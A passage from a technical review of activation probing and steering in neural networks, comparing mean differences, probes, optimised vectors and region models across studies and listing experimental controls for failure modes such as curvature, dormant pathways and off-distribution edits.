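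The direction also depended on the dataset. A probe trained on TruthfulQA had an AUC of 0.39 to 0.66 on three other sets of questions and 0.18 to 0.47 on a fourth, HaluEval. Scores below 0.5 mean that the probe tended to rank incorrect answers above correct ones. A probe trained on HaluEval reached 0.99, and its direction was almost perpendicular to the first probe's, with a cosine of 0.08. Training on several datasets raised the AUC on unseen ones to between 0.73 and 0.91 in the five larger models. The label "correctness" may therefore be too broad for a probe trained on one dataset.

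### Detection and steering on the same concepts

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared many of these methods on 500 concepts in two Gemma 2 models. For each concept, another language model wrote responses that included it, and these were paired with ordinary responses to make 144 training examples per concept. The detection test measured how well each method picked out new texts containing the concept, and it included misleading texts that used a related word in another sense.

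The steering test measured how well each method could add the concept to a model's reply to an unrelated instruction. A language model gave each reply three ratings from 0 to 2, for expressing the concept, following the instruction and being fluent. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so it is zero if any rating is zero. Ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give 1.5.

| Method | Detection (AUC) | Steering (0–2) |
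|---|---|---|
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| Autoencoder feature chosen with the training examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Optimised steering vector | 0.912 | 0.026 |
| Autoencoder feature chosen by its description | 0.695 | 0.165 |

The mean difference and the probe detected concepts equally well, but the mean difference scored more than twice as high at steering. We would expect this from the two-unit example, because a probe can include whatever cancels noise, which helps it classify but adds an unwanted change when used for steering. Wu and colleagues did not test this explanation. Detection and steering also differed for the autoencoder, where using the training examples to choose a better feature raised the detection score from 0.695 to 0.917 but slightly lowered the steering score.

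The optimised steering vector had the worst steering score in the table, although it was trained by backpropagating through the model to make responses with the concept more likely. ReFT-r1, Wu and colleagues' method, was also trained this way and was by far the best of the directions. It uses the same vector to detect the concept and to produce it, and during training it sets the size of the step according to how strongly the vector detects the concept. Optimising through the network can therefore help a great deal, but the result depends on how the training is done.

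For every method, larger steps made the model worse at following the instruction. Asking for the concept in the prompt worked better than any of the directions, most clearly in the larger model.

Jørgensen and Hansen suspected that poor feature descriptions had caused the low autoencoder scores. A language model had written the descriptions, and Wu and colleagues acknowledged that these descriptions often mention particular words and miss more abstract themes. Jørgensen and Hansen instead labelled features with the tags that people attach to posts on Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites. A feature matched a tag such as "baseball" if it was often active in posts with that tag and rarely in others. After filtering out features that seemed unlikely to influence the output, they kept the 50 best matches for each site.

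With these labels, steering at several sites in the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 came close to the AxBench score for LoRA, a light form of retraining. It still fell short of prompting. Steering with 100 random features under their original descriptions scored about as low as in AxBench. Features chosen by the new procedure steered better than random ones even under their original descriptions, so some of the gain came from choosing better features and some from better labels.

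The new test was also easier in that it covered only concepts with a well-matched feature, whereas AxBench did not select its concepts that way. Prompting scored higher on the new labels too, which suggests that the concepts were simpler.

### Regions instead of single directions

All the methods so far assume that a concept lies along one or a few lines through the whole activation space. In *From Directions to Regions*, Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026) divided the space into regions instead. Their model, a mixture of factor analysers (MFA) trained on 100 million unlabelled activations, describes each activation as the centre of a region plus an offset along ten directions specific to that region. Some regions covered a single word in different contexts, and others covered a broad theme such as film genres, where the local directions separated fantasy from detective stories.

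They tested it on a benchmark where the experimenter swaps part of the activations between two inputs and checks whether the answer changes as predicted. Three of the four tasks concern an entity's continent, language or country, and the fourth concerns the position of the correct option in a multiple-choice question. PCA, the autoencoder and MFA each supplied a set of components, and a further step selected the relevant ones. Desiderata-based masking (DBM) is that selection step used alone, presumably on the individual coordinates of the activation vector.

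| Model and variable | PCA | Autoencoder | MFA | DBM | DAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2, continent | 70.0 | 71.7 | 85.7 | 69.7 | 84.2 |
| Gemma 2, language | 56.0 | 58.9 | 64.0 | 58.0 | 69.7 |
| Gemma 2, country | 53.0 | 56.1 | 60.0 | 65.0 | 67.7 |
| Gemma 2, answer position | 77.9 | 64.9 | 80.2 | 82.1 | 92.0 |
| Llama 3.1, continent | 74.0 | 70.6 | 81.6 | 78.1 | 81.1 |
| Llama 3.1, language | 57.0 | 56.8 | 67.3 | 63.1 | 69.1 |
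| Llama 3.1, country | 54.0 | 57.6 | 62.8 | 60.4 | 64.1 |
| Llama 3.1, answer position | 74.3 | 65.6 | 70.5 | 75.0 | 91.7 |

DAS was the most accurate method in six of the eight rows, and MFA beat it by at most 1.5 points in the other two. This is a good result for MFA, which used labels only to select its components, not to learn them. DAS also beat DBM in every row, by 2.7 to 16.7 points. If DBM works on individual coordinates, this is direct evidence that learned directions locate these variables better than the best selection of units in the residual stream.

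Dropping the local directions hardly changed accuracy on facts about entities in Gemma 2, so the centres of the regions were sufficient there. On the position of the correct answer, dropping them reduced accuracy from 80% to 39%. That variable seems to depend on small differences within a region.

Shafran and colleagues also compared steering methods. To steer with a region, they moved the activation part of the way towards the region's centre μ:

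h′ = (1 − α)h + αμ

In Gemma 2, the regions' median score for concept and fluency was about twice that of the autoencoder features. In Llama 3.1 it was about a third higher, except in one layer. The regions scored higher than mean differences in most settings, but lower than ReFT-r1 and prompting.

This doesn't isolate the benefit of regions, because the formula also shrinks the original activation, and Daniel argued that shrinking it adds to the effect of such steps in GPT-2. The prompt was also only "I think that", so discarding what the model had computed from it would lose little information.

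### Mean differences and optimised vectors in speech recognition

The most direct comparison between a mean difference and a vector optimised through the network comes from speech recognition. In *How to Get the Best and Fairest Performance*, Herron, Colagrande and colleagues (2026) tried to improve three recognition models on spoken commands from 1,038 people who varied in age, sex and dialect. They computed the mean difference by subtracting the target speakers' average activation from a standard group's. For the optimised vectors, they froze the model and trained one vector per layer to reduce transcription errors.

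The mean differences hardly helped, although Herron and colleagues reported each at its best layer and strength. Their table shows the percentage of characters that the models got wrong, and the largest average improvement they list is 0.07. It is unclear whether this means percentage points or a share of the original error, but either way it is far smaller than the improvements from optimised vectors.

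| Model | No steering | Vectors optimised on speakers from the whole dataset | Vectors optimised on similar-sounding speakers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wav2vec 2.0 | 7.82 | 5.75 | 5.39 |
| HuBERT | 5.84 | 4.14 | 3.50 |
| Whisper small | 3.87 | 2.89 | 2.65 |

The vectors for similar-sounding speakers removed 31% to 40% of the errors. The improvement was largest for speakers on whom the models had performed worst, so differences between demographic groups mostly shrank.

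Optimisation, however, used the correct transcripts and adjusted every layer at once, while the mean difference used only group membership and changed one layer. Vectors trained on the whole dataset produced about three-quarters or more of the improvement, so much of it probably came from adapting to this kind of recording rather than to how a particular group speaks. A mean difference between two groups from the same dataset could not provide that general adaptation.

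Poor matching may also have distorted the mean differences. Earlier work that improved recognition with this method compared recordings of the same sentences. Herron and colleagues dropped this requirement because few speech collections can meet it, and they blame the failure on that decision. Without matched sentences, the difference between two groups includes what they said as well as how they said it, much like the stray d in the two-unit example.

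## Where perturbing a direction misleads

Poorly matched examples can produce a bad direction, as they probably did in the speech-recognition experiment. The results of perturbing a direction can also be misread. The output may change for reasons that have little to do with the variable of interest, or it may stay the same even though the network represents that variable clearly.

### Curvature and sensitive directions

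*Curvature* measures how fast the gradient changes as the activations move. Suppose that moving the activations by a along one direction and by b along a perpendicular one changes the loss by

−a + 5b²

where a lower loss means more of the intended behaviour. At the starting point, the first direction has a slope of −1 and no curvature, while the second has a slope of 0 and a curvature of 10. The gradient therefore has no component along the second direction. Yet a step of 1 along it raises the loss by 5, whichever way the step goes.

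The second entry of the steering vector (1, 0.2) supplies only about 4% of its squared length. At strength α, the vector changes the loss by −α + 0.2α², which is −0.8 at α = 1, 0 at α = 5 and +1.2 at α = 6. Without the second entry, the loss would keep falling as α grows, but that entry raises the loss in proportion to α², which eventually reverses the effect.

Azizi, Fayyazi and colleagues (2026), in *The Sharp Directions Are Against You*, looked for such components in the steering vectors of three language models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. They computed a mean-difference vector for each of four behaviours at three layers per model, giving 36 conditions. Their loss for positive sentiment was low when the model was likely to begin its reply with a word such as "Great". For sycophancy, they wanted the model to correct a user's misconception, so the loss was low when the reply was likely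 to begin with a word such as "Actually". They averaged the loss over 12 prompts, computed its Hessian with respect to the steering vector, and called the 15 directions of greatest curvature "sharp".

The sharp directions accounted for only about 1% to 5% of the steering vector's squared length. Azizi and colleagues kept only this part of the vector, rescaled it and steered with it to see its effect. The table shows how often the result went against the intended behaviour at an early, a middle and a late layer.

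| Model | Positive sentiment | Correcting misconceptions |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 69%, 74%, 77% | 53%, 84%, 96% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 88%, 79%, 76% | 99%, 100%, 100% |
| Mistral 7B | 75%, 69%, 60% | 88%, 76%, 86% |

Azizi and colleagues report that the sharp part reversed the behaviour in all 36 conditions, meaning on more than half of the inputs in each. Random directions went the wrong way on 60% to 86% of inputs in most conditions, so the results for Llama on misconceptions stand out but the sentiment results hardly do. The measure may explain the high rate for random directions. As defined, it counts an input as a failure if the unwanted word is more likely than the wanted one after steering, without subtracting the difference that existed before. The rescaling also matters, because a component with 1% to 5% of the squared length has 10% to 22% of the length, so restoring it to full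 length applies 4.5 to 10 times as much of it as ordinary steering does.

Removing the sharp part gives better evidence, because it tests the component at its natural size. The remaining vector had a cosine similarity of more than 0.974 with the original, yet it gave better results in all 25 conditions in which the models wrote full replies. At one layer of Mistral, the sentiment score rose from 0.67 to 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1. The gains on misconceptions were smaller, from 0.011 to 0.089 on a scale from 0 to 1. At one Llama layer, the best cleaned vector only restored honesty to its unsteered level. Reversing the original vector's sign made the replies worse in 6 of 10 conditions. We would expect this if the harm came from curvature, since the 5b² term in the example raises the loss whether b is positive or negative.

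High curvature is also different from high variance. Azizi and colleagues compared the two in the sentiment condition, and the 15 directions of highest curvature overlapped with the 15 of highest variance about as little as two random sets would. Removing the high-variance directions from the steering vector weakened the intended behaviour.

Azizi and colleagues attribute the erratic effects to later layers, which amplify small movements along sharp directions in ways that depend on the input. But later layers also amplified the word directions of the Jacobian lens, and swapping those directions had specific, predictable effects. A large response therefore doesn't show whether a direction is meaningful.

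### Gradients that belong to one network

A gradient can also reflect chance results of a particular network's training. In *Targeted Perturbations Reveal Brain-Like Local Coding Axes*, McNeal and Ratan Murty (2025) studied image networks that neuroscientists use as models of the visual system. A linear read-out from each trained network predicts a brain region's response to a photograph, as recorded by a scanner. The regions respond mainly to faces, bodies or scenes. The 14 standard networks predicted these responses about equally well.

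For each network, McNeal and Ratan Murty took one gradient step on the pixels of a photograph to change the predicted response. The step was small enough that people did not notice it in a pilot test. It strongly changed the prediction of the network that supplied the gradient but had little effect on the other standard networks. Although the networks made similar predictions for the original photographs, the pixel directions to which different networks were most sensitive were close to perpendicular.

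The results were different for networks with *robust training*, which includes deliberately perturbed images among the training examples. Steps computed on one of these networks also affected the others, though less than they affected the original network. Robust networks needed larger changes to produce the same effect, and people could interpret them. For example, steps chosen to raise the predicted response of the face region made a picture look more face-like. Noise of the same size had less effect.

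But the robust networks all had the same design and differed only in the strength of their robust training, while the standard networks had various designs. Some of the agreement may therefore come from the shared design. The gradients were also taken with respect to pixels, which all the networks share. But unit 5 in one network has no counterpart in another, so an experimenter working on hidden activations would have to compute a new direction in the second network and compare the effects of the two directions.

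### Effects that change sign between inputs

An intervention can work on average and still have the opposite effect on many inputs. If the score is the product of two units' activations, adding 1 to the first activation changes the score by the value of the second. When the second activation is 3, 2 and −1 on three inputs, the score rises by 1.33 on average but falls by 1 on the third input.

Steering vectors in language models often behave like this. Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) found in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors* that some behaviours could be steered reliably and others hardly at all. In *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun (2025) looked for the cause in Llama 2 7B Chat. He used 36 sets of questions about an assistant's behaviour and personality. Each question had one answer that showed the behaviour and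 one that didn't. For each set, he computed a mean-difference vector from 250 pairs of answers, then tested it on 500 new questions by measuring how much steering changed the difference between the two answers' logits.

Steering made the intended answer less likely on about a third of the questions, with the share ranging from 3% to 50% across the question sets. Braun found two properties of the training activations that predicted this effect.

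*Directional agreement* is the average cosine similarity between the steering vector, which is the mean difference across pairs, and the difference within each pair. If two pairs have the differences (1, 0.5) and (1, −0.5), their mean is (1, 0), and each difference has a cosine similarity of 0.89 with it. If the differences are instead (1, 3) and (1, −3), the mean is the same, but each cosine similarity is only 0.32. Since the steering vector is identical in both cases, the vector alone doesn't show that it fits the first set much better.

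Disagreement also shortens the steering vector, because differences that point different ways partly cancel in the average. A typical difference was about twice as long as the steering vector in the most steerable sets and more than four times as long in the least steerable. If all the differences in a set had the same length, these ratios would correspond to average cosines with the steering vector of about 0.5 and less than 0.25.

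The other predictor is how well the steering direction separates the two kinds of answer. Braun projected the activations onto it and computed

d′ = |m₊ − m₋| / √((s₊² + s₋²) / 2)

where m₊ and m₋ are the mean projections for answers with and without the behaviour, and s₊ and s₋ are their standard deviations. With means of 1 and −1, d′ is 4 if both standard deviations are 0.5, and 1 if both are 2. Sets with a higher d′ tended to have larger steering effects and fewer reversals.

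Neither property guarantees reliable steering. Braun compared seven ways of writing the training prompts, some of which told the model to show or avoid the behaviour. These instructions made the differences within a set agree much more closely, and in some versions ten pairs were enough to produce nearly the same vector as the full data. Yet no version steered clearly better than the others, and steering had the opposite of the intended effect on between 29% and 43% of questions. This may be because the instruction adds the same difference to every pair, which increases agreement without bringing the vector closer to what the model uses to answer a new question.

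Braun concludes that adding one constant vector is too simple for behaviours that the model does not represent linearly. This fits with Azizi and colleagues' emphasis on curvature, which makes the gradient differ between inputs. Braun tested one model on questions with two fixed answers, so the exact proportions may not carry over to free text.

### Properties that a direction reads but does not control

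Braun also fitted linear classifiers to the two kinds of answer. Even for behaviours that were hard to steer, the classifiers' directions separated the activations with little overlap. This is weak evidence that a property can be readable from activations but hard to control by steering, because Braun fitted each classifier to 1,000 activation vectors with 4,096 entries and then plotted the same 1,000 vectors. With so many more dimensions than examples, a linear classifier can separate almost any two groups, including randomly labelled ones.

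In *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026) asked Gemma 2 2B questions about 50 invented things, such as "What is the capital of Norlandia?", and 50 real ones. From layer 5 onwards, a probe separated the two groups perfectly (an AUC of 1) on examples it had not been fitted to. The model still made up answers to about 70% of the questions about invented things.

The mean difference between the groups also separated them perfectly, but adding it made the model refuse less often. Galeone and colleagues found that refusals did not change when they amplified a sparse autoencoder feature for unfamiliar names by up to 50 times, or when they disabled the 500 MLP units in one layer that best distinguished the groups. These detectors may partly pick up odd spelling, since the length of a name's initial embedding was enough to classify 83% of the questions. However,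 one attention head also distinguished obscure real names from common ones, with an AUC of 0.993.

The mean difference gives some control over refusals, since the direction lowers them. But it was wrong to assume that strengthening the signal for "invented" would make the model act on it.

For comparison, Galeone and colleagues studied a behaviour that was easy to control. The model normally wrapped JSON, a common data format, in code-block markers. They took the direction that raises the score of an opening brace relative to that of the markers. Projections onto this direction showed which format the model was about to use, and adding it removed the markers from every answer. None of 100 random directions of the same length did so.

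They then compared directions by angle. For refusals, they built a controlling direction from the output weights of words such as "No" and "cannot", minus those of words such as "Yes" and "The". They built a detecting direction in the same way from words that tend to open cautious and confident answers. The cosine similarity between the two directions was 0.12 in Gemma and between 0.12 and 0.20 across four models. Gemma's similarity was almost the same before it was trained to follow instructions.

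This number may be consistent simply because the word lists overlap. Both directions add the weights for "I" and subtract those for "The", while "It" counts positively in one and negatively in the other. If the weights for different words were perpendicular and equally long, these three overlaps would produce a cosine of 0.11. If this explanation is right, the number reflects the choice of words more than any relation between knowing and acting.

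Galeone and colleagues also conclude that the angle does not predict control, because the JSON format was easy to control even though its mean difference, too, was nearly perpendicular to the controlling direction. They found it more informative to test how well a direction works as a detector. The direction that controlled the format also detected it almost perfectly, whereas the refusal direction detected invented names with an AUC of only about 0.7.

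The proposed remedy was to rotate the detecting direction by 15 degrees towards the refusal direction. On new questions, steering with the rotated direction raised refusals from 40% to 73% for obviously invented names and from 13% to 60% for plausible ones, and the model wrongly refused one of 55 real questions. It is hard to attribute these increases to the rotation, because this test compared the rotated direction only with no steering. In a smaller preliminary test on 20 invented names, the unrotated direction produced 17 refusals and the rotated one 18.

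In *On Reasoning Correctness Directions*, Nwadike, Zuhri and colleagues (2026) trained a small transformer, with 3 million parameters, on a puzzle in which the player combines six numbers by arithmetic to reach a target. The model writes out its search, including where it abandons an attempt and goes back. The researchers could determine correctness at every step by calculating exactly whether the target was still reachable after each move.

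Linear probes predicted from the model's activations whether its final answer would be correct. They beat chance early in the search and reached an AUC of about 0.94 by the end. Some of the late accuracy may be easy to achieve, because the model has written most of the solution by then. Nwadike and colleagues also computed mean differences, and they optimised vectors directly to make a correct final answer more likely. None of the three methods gave a direction that consistently improved the model's reasoning.

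This may be due more to the variable than to the methods. A signal that the search has gone wrong doesn't specify which two numbers to combine next, and a fixed vector can't supply the right pair because that pair differs from puzzle to puzzle. At most, the vector could make the model go back sooner, which helps only if the model then finds a better move. Cho and colleagues did reduce errors by steering along a correctness direction in larger models, but only by a few percentage points.

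### Changing the answer without changing the state

When steering produces the intended answer, an experimenter may wrongly conclude that it changed a particular variable inside the model. Suppose a model is adding 3 to a running total of 4. An edit could make it output 9 by changing the total to 6 or by directly favouring the word "9". The experimenter can distinguish these by repeating the edit when the model has to add 5 instead. The answer will be 11 if the edit changes the total, and still 9 if it favours the word.

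In *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) ran a test of this kind. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to follow a sequence of moves and write down the state after each one. In one version, the moves correspond to the turns and flips of a square. In the other, they follow the rules of the quaternions, a number system in which the order of multiplication matters. Part of each state depends only on how often each move occurred, and one further bit depends on the order of the moves.

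They located the bit by taking mean differences between states that differed only in this bit, and kept a 16-dimensional subspace, which they call a register. Then they flipped the bit in the activations and left the written text unchanged. If the model computes from the edited value, it should apply the next move to the new state. It did so on 91% of test items for the square and 80% for the quaternions, counting only items where the old and new states lead to different results. With edits of the same rank in random subspaces, it did so on about 2%.

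When Shih and colleagues kept the edited state and changed the next move, the result changed to match. They also copied in a real activation for the new state from a text where a different move followed. In the quaternion version, the model applied the move in the current text on 80% of items and repeated the other text's result on 20%. These results are strong evidence that the edit changed a state that the model then used in its computation. A Mistral model behaved the same way.

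Shih and colleagues next steered the quaternion model with a *function vector*, which averages the outputs of selected attention heads over prompts that demonstrate a task. This produced the target state on 64% of new items, not far below the register edit. But the changes that the two methods made to the activations had a median cosine similarity of 0.254, an angle of about 75 degrees. Between 5.7% and 13.4% of the function vector's squared length lay inside the register. They conclude that the function vector does not write directly into the register, though they allow that it may use another register or that later layers may convert it.

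A simpler explanation could be that much of the effect came from the part of the function vector that lies along the register edit. A random change would have only about 0.45% of its squared length in 16 of the model's 3,584 dimensions, so the function vector points into the register far more than chance would suggest. It was also 2.19 times as long as the register edit. Multiplying this by the cosine between the two gives about 0.56, so steering moved the activations more than half as far along the register edit as the edit itself did. Steering again with this part removed would show whether the explanation is right.

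Shih and colleagues then asked whether function vectors recreate the activations a model has when it performs a task normally. They gave a Qwen model examples of changing verbs to the past tense, and a Llama model examples of translating English to Spanish. For each, they compared a prompt with correct examples to one with the same answers shuffled among the examples. The difference between the two activations at the last position gives the size of a natural change.

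The steering vectors that worked were 77 times as long as the median natural change in Qwen and 26 times as long in Llama. They produced 54% and 82%, respectively, of the effect of replacing the activations at that position in all remaining layers with those from the correct prompt. Steps of natural size did very little, and copying the natural activation into just one layer produced less than 2% of the full effect.

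The failure of the single copy is not very surprising, because the shuffled examples remain in the prompt and later layers can still read them from the other positions. The lengths are a separate reason for caution. Suppose a unit in a later layer computes max(0, h − 10), where h normally lies between 0 and 2. The unit is always zero on ordinary inputs, but adding 20 to h switches it on, and the output then depends on a connection that the model never normally uses. Such an activation is *off-distribution*, meaning that no ordinary input produces it, and its effects may not reveal how the model normally works.

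Comparing a perturbation with one along a random direction of the same length only partly controls for size. In Llama, the task's own direction was clearly more effective than others, but in Qwen, several other structured directions of the same length also worked. The success of the task's direction in Qwen was therefore not evidence that the task was special.

### Dormant pathways

Even a change of modest size can act through a connection that is normally idle. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) describe the problem in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?* It concerns experiments that swap the projection onto a direction between two inputs, as distributed alignment search does. A network with three units shows how it works. For an input x, the units have the values

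a = x  b = 0  c = x

and the output is c + 2b. The network therefore returns x, using only the third unit. The first unit copies the input but has no effect on the output. The second would affect the output but is always zero.

The direction v = (0.71, 0.71, 0) combines the two units that do not normally contribute to the output. The projection of the activations onto v is 0.71x, so a probe along v recovers the input x exactly. We can then run the network on an input of 1 and replace this projection with its value for an input of 5.

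| Intervention | a, b, c | Output |
|---|---|---|
| None, x = 1 | 1, 0, 1 | 1 |
| None, x = 5 | 5, 0, 5 | 5 |
| Swap the projection onto v | 3, 2, 1 | 5 |
| Swap the first unit only | 5, 0, 1 | 1 |
| Swap the second unit only | 1, 0, 1 | 1 |
| Swap the third unit only | 1, 0, 5 | 5 |

The swap along v gives exactly the right output, although the unit that the network uses stays at 1. The first unit's value differs between the two inputs, and swapping along v transfers this difference to the second unit, which affects the output. Swapping either unit alone would not have this effect. An experimenter who judged v by its accuracy as a probe and its success in swaps would conclude that it carries the input.

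A search that optimises the result of the swap may well find such a direction. Makelov and colleagues report cases in real language models, both when the model names the recipient and when it recalls facts. They recommend gathering further evidence before accepting a direction, and describe a successful case in which earlier work had already established where the model stored the variable. In the example, separating v into its two parts exposes the problem, because the part that can affect the output never varies on ordinary inputs.

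In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) argue that Makelov and colleagues define an illusion so broadly that the definition covers explanations most researchers would find acceptable. They also argue that the reported cases partly result from how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their directions.

The definition is broad enough to include genuine encoding directions, which can also have a part that later layers ignore. In the earlier example where later layers compute x1 − x2, the mean difference (1, 0) is the sum of (0.5, −0.5) and (0.5, 0.5), and the second part has no effect on the output. An ignored part is therefore not enough reason to dismiss a direction. The case against a direction is stronger if the remaining part is inactive on ordinary inputs, as the second unit is in the three-unit network. It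 also helps to check whether the direction agrees with one found by another method. The mean difference between inputs in the three-unit network is (0.71, 0, 0.71), which has a cosine of only 0.5 with v. For sentiment in GPT-2 small, the corresponding cosine was 0.87.

### Variables that do not lie along a line

Some variables do not correspond to a single direction. Engels, Michaud and colleagues found in *Not All Language Model Features Are Linear* (2024) that language models represent the days of the week and the months of the year as circles. Their interventions indicated that models use these circles to answer questions such as which day comes two days after Monday.

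Steering and ablation along one direction both fail when a feature's values lie on a circle. Suppose the seven days of the week are evenly spaced around a circle of radius 1, with Monday at (1, 0), Tuesday at (0.62, 0.78), Thursday at (−0.90, 0.43) and Friday at (−0.90, −0.43). The step from Monday to Tuesday is (−0.38, 0.78). Adding the same step to Friday gives (−1.28, 0.35), which is closest to Thursday, so the vector that moves Monday one day later moves Friday one day earlier.

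Removing the second coordinate merges Thursday with Friday, Wednesday with Saturday, and Tuesday with Sunday, but doesn't affect Monday. An experimenter who tested only Monday would conclude that the direction was irrelevant. Averaging over all seven days would not help either, since their average lies at the centre of the circle.

The circle lies in a plane, so removing two perpendicular directions in that plane eliminates the variable, and rotating the activations within the plane moves every day forward by one. Other variables might lie on more complicated curves. An experimenter could train a neural network to learn a transformation that straightens them, apply it, swap one of the resulting coordinates between two inputs, and then reverse the transformation.

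Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that, under fairly general assumptions, an unrestricted transformation can match any network to any algorithm. A perfect score in a test that allows such transformations is therefore no evidence that the network implements the algorithm. They also got perfect scores when they ran this test for the recipient task on language models with random weights, which can't perform the task.

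A network with one hidden unit shows the freedom we have in labeling activations. It receives two bits and returns 1 if they differ. The unit has a different value for each of the four inputs, and we can label these values in at least two ways.

| Input bits | Unit | Account 1: first bit, second bit | Account 2: equal or different, first bit | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 1 | 0, 0 | equal, 0 | 0 |
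| 0, 1 | 2 | 0, 1 | different, 0 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 3 | 1, 0 | different, 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 4 | 1, 1 | equal, 1 | 0 |

According to the first account, the unit stores the two bits separately and a later step compares them, while according to the second, the network has already compared them. We can test the first account by starting from the input 0, 0 and replacing the first bit with a 1. The table gives a unit value of 3 and an output of 1, as predicted. We can test the second by starting from the same input and replacing "equal" with "different", which changes the unit value to 2 and again gives the predicted output of 1. Both accounts' predictions are correct for every possible swap, although the accounts differ on whether the network has compared the bits by this point.

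The labels work because the transformation can map each activation separately, like a look-up table. A single direction can't do this, so a successful swap along one is informative. The restriction to straight lines therefore contributes to the evidence, though it can also cause errors. Researchers who relax it need some other limit, such as a small number of dimensions or a test on inputs that weren't used to fit the transformation.

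### Controls for each failure

Every one of these problems has at least one practical check.

| Possible failure | Control |
|---|---|
| The direction is sensitive but carries no variable | Compare it with random, covariance-matched and other meaningful directions of the same length. Use several strengths and measure unrelated outputs too. |
| The gradient is peculiar to one network | Compute the direction again in a separately trained network and compare the effects. |
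| The average hides reversals | Report the change from the unsteered output for every input, with the share that moves the wrong way. Give the same share for random directions. |
| The property is readable but gives no control | Test the probe on new examples, then steer and ablate along its direction. Include a behaviour that is known to respond. |
| The edit pushes the answer without changing the state | Change the next operation and check that the answer follows. |
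| The activation is off-distribution | Compare the size of the edit with natural differences between inputs, and repeat the test at that size. |
| The edit uses a dormant pathway | Test the parts of the direction separately and check that each varies on ordinary inputs. |
| The variable is not a line | Test every value of the variable, and allow a few more dimensions. |
| The transformation is too flexible | Fit the same kind of transformation to a network with random weights. |

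Counting reversals requires no new runs, because the experimenter already has the output for each input. Changing the next operation is much harder. Shih and colleagues could do it because they knew exactly how each move should change the state. No one has such a rule for sentiment or refusal, so studies of these behaviours have to rely on the weaker checks.
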